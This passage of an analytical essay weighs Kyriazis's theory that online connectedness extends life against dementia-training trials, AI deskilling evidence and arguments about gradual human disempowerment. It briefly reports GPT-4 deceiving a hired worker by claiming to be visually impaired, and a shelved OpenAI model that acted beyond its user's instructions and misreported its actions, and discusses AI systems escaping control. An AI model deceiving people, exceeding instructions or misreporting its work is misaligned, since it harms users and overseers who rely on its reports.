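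Kyriazis expects meaningful use to help and trivial use not to, but these figures can't test so specific a prediction. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, which reviewed 31 studies of older adults and pooled the results of 25. Internet users had 1.49 times the odds of better cognitive function. The odds ratio was 1.55 for social use, 1.46 for entertainment and 1.38 for practical uses such as banking and searching for information, but the differences were not statistically significant.

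That is awkward for Kyriazis, because on his account streaming films should do much less for the mind than looking for information. The American cohort study does not support him either. People who took up banking or ordering repeat medication online had a slower decline in orientation (knowing the date, for example), much as new users of social media did. He could fairly object that the categories are crude, since entertainment includes difficult games and social use includes both serious discussion and idle scrolling. The studies' results also varied enormously. Still, if the benefit is about as large whatever people do online, a likely explanation is that healthier and better-off people are more likely to be online.

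### Trials of mental training

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the training. The longest follow-up comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group with no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. Researchers randomly chose some of those who completed at least eight sessions for booster training about one year and three years after the start, with up to four sessions each time.

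NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed training as a computer task in which participants identified an object in the centre of the screen while spotting a target near the edge. The images appeared for ever shorter times, and the task became harder as a person improved. The memory and reasoning courses taught strategies instead and didn't adapt to a person's progress.

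In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A hazard ratio below 1 means a group was diagnosed with dementia at a lower rate than the control group. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are also compatible with no difference.

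| Group | Dementia diagnoses | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (48.7%) | Reference |
| Memory, all participants | 231 of 516 (44.8%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, all participants | 223 of 502 (44.4%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, all participants | 223 of 512 (43.6%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Memory with boosters | 123 of 271 (45.4%) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |
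| Reasoning with boosters | 119 of 264 (45.1%) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Speed with boosters | 105 of 264 (39.8%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters | 92 of 201 (45.8%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

None of the three courses had a statistically significant effect across everyone assigned to it. The only significant effect was among people who had speed training with boosters, whose rate of dementia diagnosis was 25% lower. That would be an impressive effect for at most 18 sessions, and an earlier ten-year follow-up had also found less dementia in the speed group.

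The booster result calls for caution, because people could receive boosters only if they had completed most of the first course, and those who had not were more likely to develop dementia (51.9%). The control group was not filtered in this way. A fairer comparison, between people in the speed group who were randomly given boosters and equally diligent people who were not, gave a hazard ratio of 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. The study's preregistration also left out the booster analysis. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial's design from the beginning. One of the authors owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

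The result doesn't fit Kyriazis's theory especially well. The speed task is demanding and adaptive, as hormesis would require, but spotting shapes on a screen doesn't make people more useful to the global brain. Reasoning is closer to what he recommends, but the reasoning course had no clear effect on dementia. There also isn't any sign that speed training helped people live longer. Over the 20 years, 76% of the speed group and 77% of the control group died, at average ages of 83.7 and 84.1. The trial wasn't designed to test survival, and these figures don't separate people who had boosters from those who didn't. A larger trial of the speed training, PACT, may settle whether it affects dementia risk. According to Michigan Public (2026), PACT has enrolled about 7,500 people and asks them to complete 45 sessions over several years.

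A British trial tested something closer to everyday internet use. For *A digital intervention to protect cognitive health in older adults*, Little, Essery and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,563 people aged 60 to 85 with low reasoning scores. One group got a website that encouraged exercise, a Mediterranean diet and brain-training games, a second got the same website with brief personal support, and a control group got a page of advice. After a year, compared with the control group, the website-only group scored 0.50 points higher on a reasoning test and the group with support scored 0.97 points higher.

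These gains were small compared with the rise in the control group's average, from 15.1 to 18.3. Some of that rise may have come from practice, or from the tendency of people picked for low scores to score higher when retested. About a third of each website group had no result at 12 months, compared with a fifth of the control group. Even if the benefit is real, the trial can't show how much came from the games and how much from exercise or diet. Little and colleagues plan to report dementia diagnoses after five years.

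### Using AI and handing over the thinking

None of these studies was about AI systems that can do the thinking for their users, but Kyriazis's distinction between actionable and routine information leads to a clear prediction about them. In the 2013 paper, he recommends novelty, creativity, goal-seeking and "the avoidance of routine", and he counts too little stimulation as unhealthy. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report and sends it off unread has received plenty of information but has hardly had to respond to it. Taken strictly, Kyriazis's theory predicts no benefit from this, and possibly harm if it replaces work the person used to do.

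AI can also make people think harder, for example by questioning an argument or setting a problem. For the 2023 review, ChatGPT generated a small amount of background text, which the authors checked. They also used it to test their ideas, discussing and modifying its feedback, which is much closer to what Kyriazis recommends.

Research on students supports the distinction. A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. However, neither use helped consistently, and only 52 of the 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. The pattern fits Kyriazis's view, but the fact that people learn by practising also explains it, without any transfer of resources from germ cells. The review also covered learning, not ageing.

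Some evidence suggests that professionals can lose skills too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

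If AI did cause the decline, Kyriazis's definition has a gap. This kind of system marks a suspicious spot on the screen, and the doctor must examine it and decide what to do. That is new, meaningful information that requires action, so by his definition it should keep the mind in good condition. But the doctor no longer has to search for the spot unaided, and searching was the skill that seemed to decline. To predict who benefits from AI, Kyriazis's theory would have to account for which parts of the thinking people still do themselves, as well as whether they respond to the machine's output.

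## Coevolution compared with the case for AI risk

Kyriazis doesn't discuss danger from AI in any of the ten Lifeboat essays. He presents technology in them mostly as protection against infections, famine and accidents. The one "dystopian, dehumanised society" he describes is a world of endless hospital visits for people who want medicine to keep them young. His wider argument still bears on AI risk, because the longer life he promises is conditional. In *Alchemy vs Networks*, he tells readers that evolution will keep them alive longer "as long as you are useful to the whole", but he doesn't say what happens to people who stop being useful.

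In 2014 Kyriazis assumed that technological society "depends upon our intelligence in order to survive". Part of the case for AI risk starts from the possibility that this dependence will end.

### Institutions that need people

The case for AI risk often involves a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss of human influence that wouldn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly. This need is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

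Governments, for example, have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was already democratic when it found the oil.

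In the milder version of their scenario, people become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kyriazis's readers might live long and comfortable lives there, but with little say in how society is run. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, which also makes longer lives unlikely.

### The usefulness rule with AI added

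Kyriazis argues that keeping experienced people alive makes economic sense because raising and training their replacements would cost more. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train and can't be copied directly, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. If an AI copy can do an experienced person's job, that person is no longer expensive to replace.

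Suppose a person adds 100 units of value at a cost of 40, and an AI system then becomes able to do the same work at a cost of 5. The person can still improve on the AI's work, but only by 10 units.

| Who does the work | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| AI alone | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Person and AI together | 110 | 45 | 65 |

The person is as capable as before, but keeping them now lowers the net value by 30. The rule would support keeping them only if they added more than 40 units or cost less than 10. Kyriazis's Law of Requisite Usefulness leaves out cost and makes retention proportional to contribution, but its result is also harsh. The person's contribution has fallen from 100 to 10, so under this law the system should keep them for a tenth as long.

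The example assumes that AI is plentiful. If computing power were scarce and the same AI system could produce a net 70 units in another job, the best arrangement would be to keep the person in their current job and use the AI in the other, for a total of 130. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it could protect many jobs for a while. The protection would weaken as computing power grew. The person's cost could also rise above 40 if demand from AI systems raised the price of energy and land.

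If being useful lengthens people's lives at all, it is probably because societies take care of people they value. People could lose that care if employers and governments no longer needed them.

### Whether a merger would protect people

Kyriazis could reply that the noeme already combines a person with technology, so there is no separate human for the system to drop. But at present the two are easy to separate. A user can switch to another AI service, and an employer can keep the software and dismiss the employee. The reply would work only if people and technology merged much more closely, and evolutionary biologists have considered what that would involve.

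Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg share Kyriazis's premise that humans and technology could become one evolving system. In the opening of their 2025 article, reproduced in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they compare this to the origin of complex cells, when two ancient microbes joined to form a new kind of organism. They imagine an AI system spread throughout society that learns from people and comes to shape them, though it doesn't reproduce. Natural selection might then act on humans and AI as a unit.

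*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education among the early signs of coevolution. In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. That division of labour fits badly with Kyriazis's expectation that reproduction will fade. If reproduction is a large part of what humans contribute, giving it up would leave them with less to offer.

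Rainey and Hochberg are also more guarded about the outcome. Hochberg says such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, but accepts that past transitions often involved a loss of autonomy. He and Rainey warn that AI could become uncontrollable if it began to evolve by natural selection. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, they find it hard to predict whether a merger would be adaptive, and want people to steer it in a way that preserves human agency.

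Rainey has also set a standard for a merger, under which human-AI pairs would have to reproduce as pairs and pass on their shared traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that this could happen if people copied the algorithms on parents' AI devices to their children's devices. By this standard, the noeme isn't a new evolutionary individual, since children don't inherit their mother's username and online connections. The noeme might not be a single mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human-AI composite would need to become a cognitive individual, so Kyriazis would need separate evidence for a merged mind.

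Even a complete merger might not protect the human part. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) draws this warning from the complex cell, which formed when two microbes merged. One of them became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Rainey thinks humans could become similarly essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. He gives the example of companies that store their routines in AI systems, which people could copy to start new companies. Competition might then favour companies that keep employees only as far as they comply with the AI's routines.

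The hypothetical example supports the same conclusion. In it, a merged unit of person and AI has a net value of 65. If the human part shrank until it subtracted only 8 from the unit's value while still adding 10, the net value would be 97, and selection would favour the change.

The reply has some force, because mitochondria have lasted for more than a billion years, and a merged humanity might be equally hard to remove. But this would preserve the human lineage, not individual people. The human body constantly replaces its skin and blood cells, even though they are useful and fully part of it.

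### Schneider's control problem

Schneider also expects people to become parts of a global brain, and she thinks they can join it through a phone, without brain implants. Her argument has three steps. First, AI systems surpass humans in at least some abilities. Second, one or more of them work with leading apps and search engines as a worldwide system. Third, people become "nodes" in that system by exchanging information with it in both directions. She considers the first and third steps true already, but finds it hard to tell whether the worldwide system exists and thinks it likely within five to ten years. People can't be nodes in a system that doesn't exist yet, so her argument works better as a forecast.

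Her main worry is what she calls the AI Megasystem Control Problem. Companies build their AI services separately, but the services may organise themselves into a larger system that nobody designed or can fully inspect. Methods for aligning a single AI system might not work on it. Kyriazis has no equivalent of this problem, because he assumes that what is good for the network will be good for its useful members.

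One of Schneider's examples shows that a person can be useful to an AI system without being treated well by it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and deceived the person by claiming to be visually impaired. If a global brain developed its own goals, it could also use people in many ways that didn't benefit them.

### Privacy

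In *Online anonymity, privacy, and longevity*, Kyriazis argues that people who obey the law have nothing to fear from losing their privacy. He writes that it hardly matters if the CIA knows how much coffee they drink or the whole world knows their birthday. He thinks criminal misuse of personal information is rare, and compares worrying about it to stopping the sale of knives because somebody might injure you with one.

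His examples make the risk look smaller than it is. Banks and other services use dates of birth to check identity, so a birthday is useful to a fraudster. Obeying the law protects people only while the law and its enforcers are fair, and personal data can outlast a government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could let a state monitor people far more closely and stop protests before they had any effect. That would affect law-abiding citizens, including those who had never posted anything political.

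His advice to use a single username everywhere adds to the problem, because it makes harmless details from different sites easy to combine into one profile. In *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, Loewith (2025) proposes that the balance of power between coevolving parties depends on how well they predict each other. People have usually understood the animals and plants they evolved with better than those species understood them. Readers who follow Kyriazis's advice would become easier for AI systems to predict, without learning more about those systems.

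The advice is especially risky under Kyriazis's own rule, because if a system keeps people according to their usefulness, someone with early memory loss has a strong reason to hide it from the system.

Kyriazis could fairly say that friendship and collaboration require some openness, and that loneliness is bad for health. But people can have close friends and useful discussions online while using several usernames and keeping their medical history private. He offers no evidence that giving up more privacy than this would lengthen anyone's life.

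### Money

In *The Seven Fallacies of Aging*, Kyriazis claims that escaping ageing will depend on intellectual effort and that money is irrelevant. He reasons that hundreds of millions of people would have to take part, so a small elite couldn't keep the benefits secret. But 500 million people are only about 6% of the world's population. The richest 6% could meet his condition by themselves, and everyone else could know what they were doing without being able to join them.

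AI makes the claim harder to defend because it can increasingly do intellectual work at low cost. Intellectual effort may therefore become a less reliable way to earn a living or a place in society. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI took over that work, people's incomes would depend on what they owned or what the state gave them. Those who already had wealth would be better off than those who had only their effort to offer.

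Many online services are free because companies earn money from users' data, so people who can't afford to pay may have to give up more of their privacy to take part.

### Choosing a rule other than usefulness

Another reply to the hypothetical example is that people don't have to treat one another this way. Most societies already pay pensions to people who have stopped working and care for people who will never be able to work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader case against gradual disempowerment. He argues that people who warn of it include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that could slow it down, such as organised opposition. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

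Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs, the problem would move from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies that kept people on would also be at a competitive disadvantage. In the example, a company that keeps the person has a net value of 65, while a rival that relies on AI alone has 95, so the first company may not survive unless the law holds both to the same rule.

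Pensions don't settle the matter, because governments that pay them still need today's workers, who expect pensions of their own. Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but they can fail. Choosing another rule is still a better reply than appealing to a merger, provided people act while institutions still need them.

Kyriazis could not easily use this reply, because he writes that evolution will end ageing "independently of whether we want it or not", which leaves little room for choice. If people can choose the rules, laws about work, income and AI may matter more to their future than how many online connections they have, and he gives no advice about such laws in the ten essays.

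### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) is a Reuters report of news from the Wall Street Journal. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that the model could do things its user hadn't asked for and then report its actions inaccurately. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

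These faults count against the idea that people and AI will merge by default into a beneficial partnership, without anyone having to steer it. A person who relies on an AI system as part of their own thinking needs it to stay within their instructions and report its work accurately. OpenAI's tests suggest that developers can't assume even a very advanced model will do either.

The decision also gives some support to the view that people can choose, because OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell. Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

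The case doesn't show that a good partnership between humans and AI is impossible, since the tests found the faults before release. It also provides little evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. For example, a model that passed all of OpenAI's tests could still replace the workers whose taxes a government relies on.
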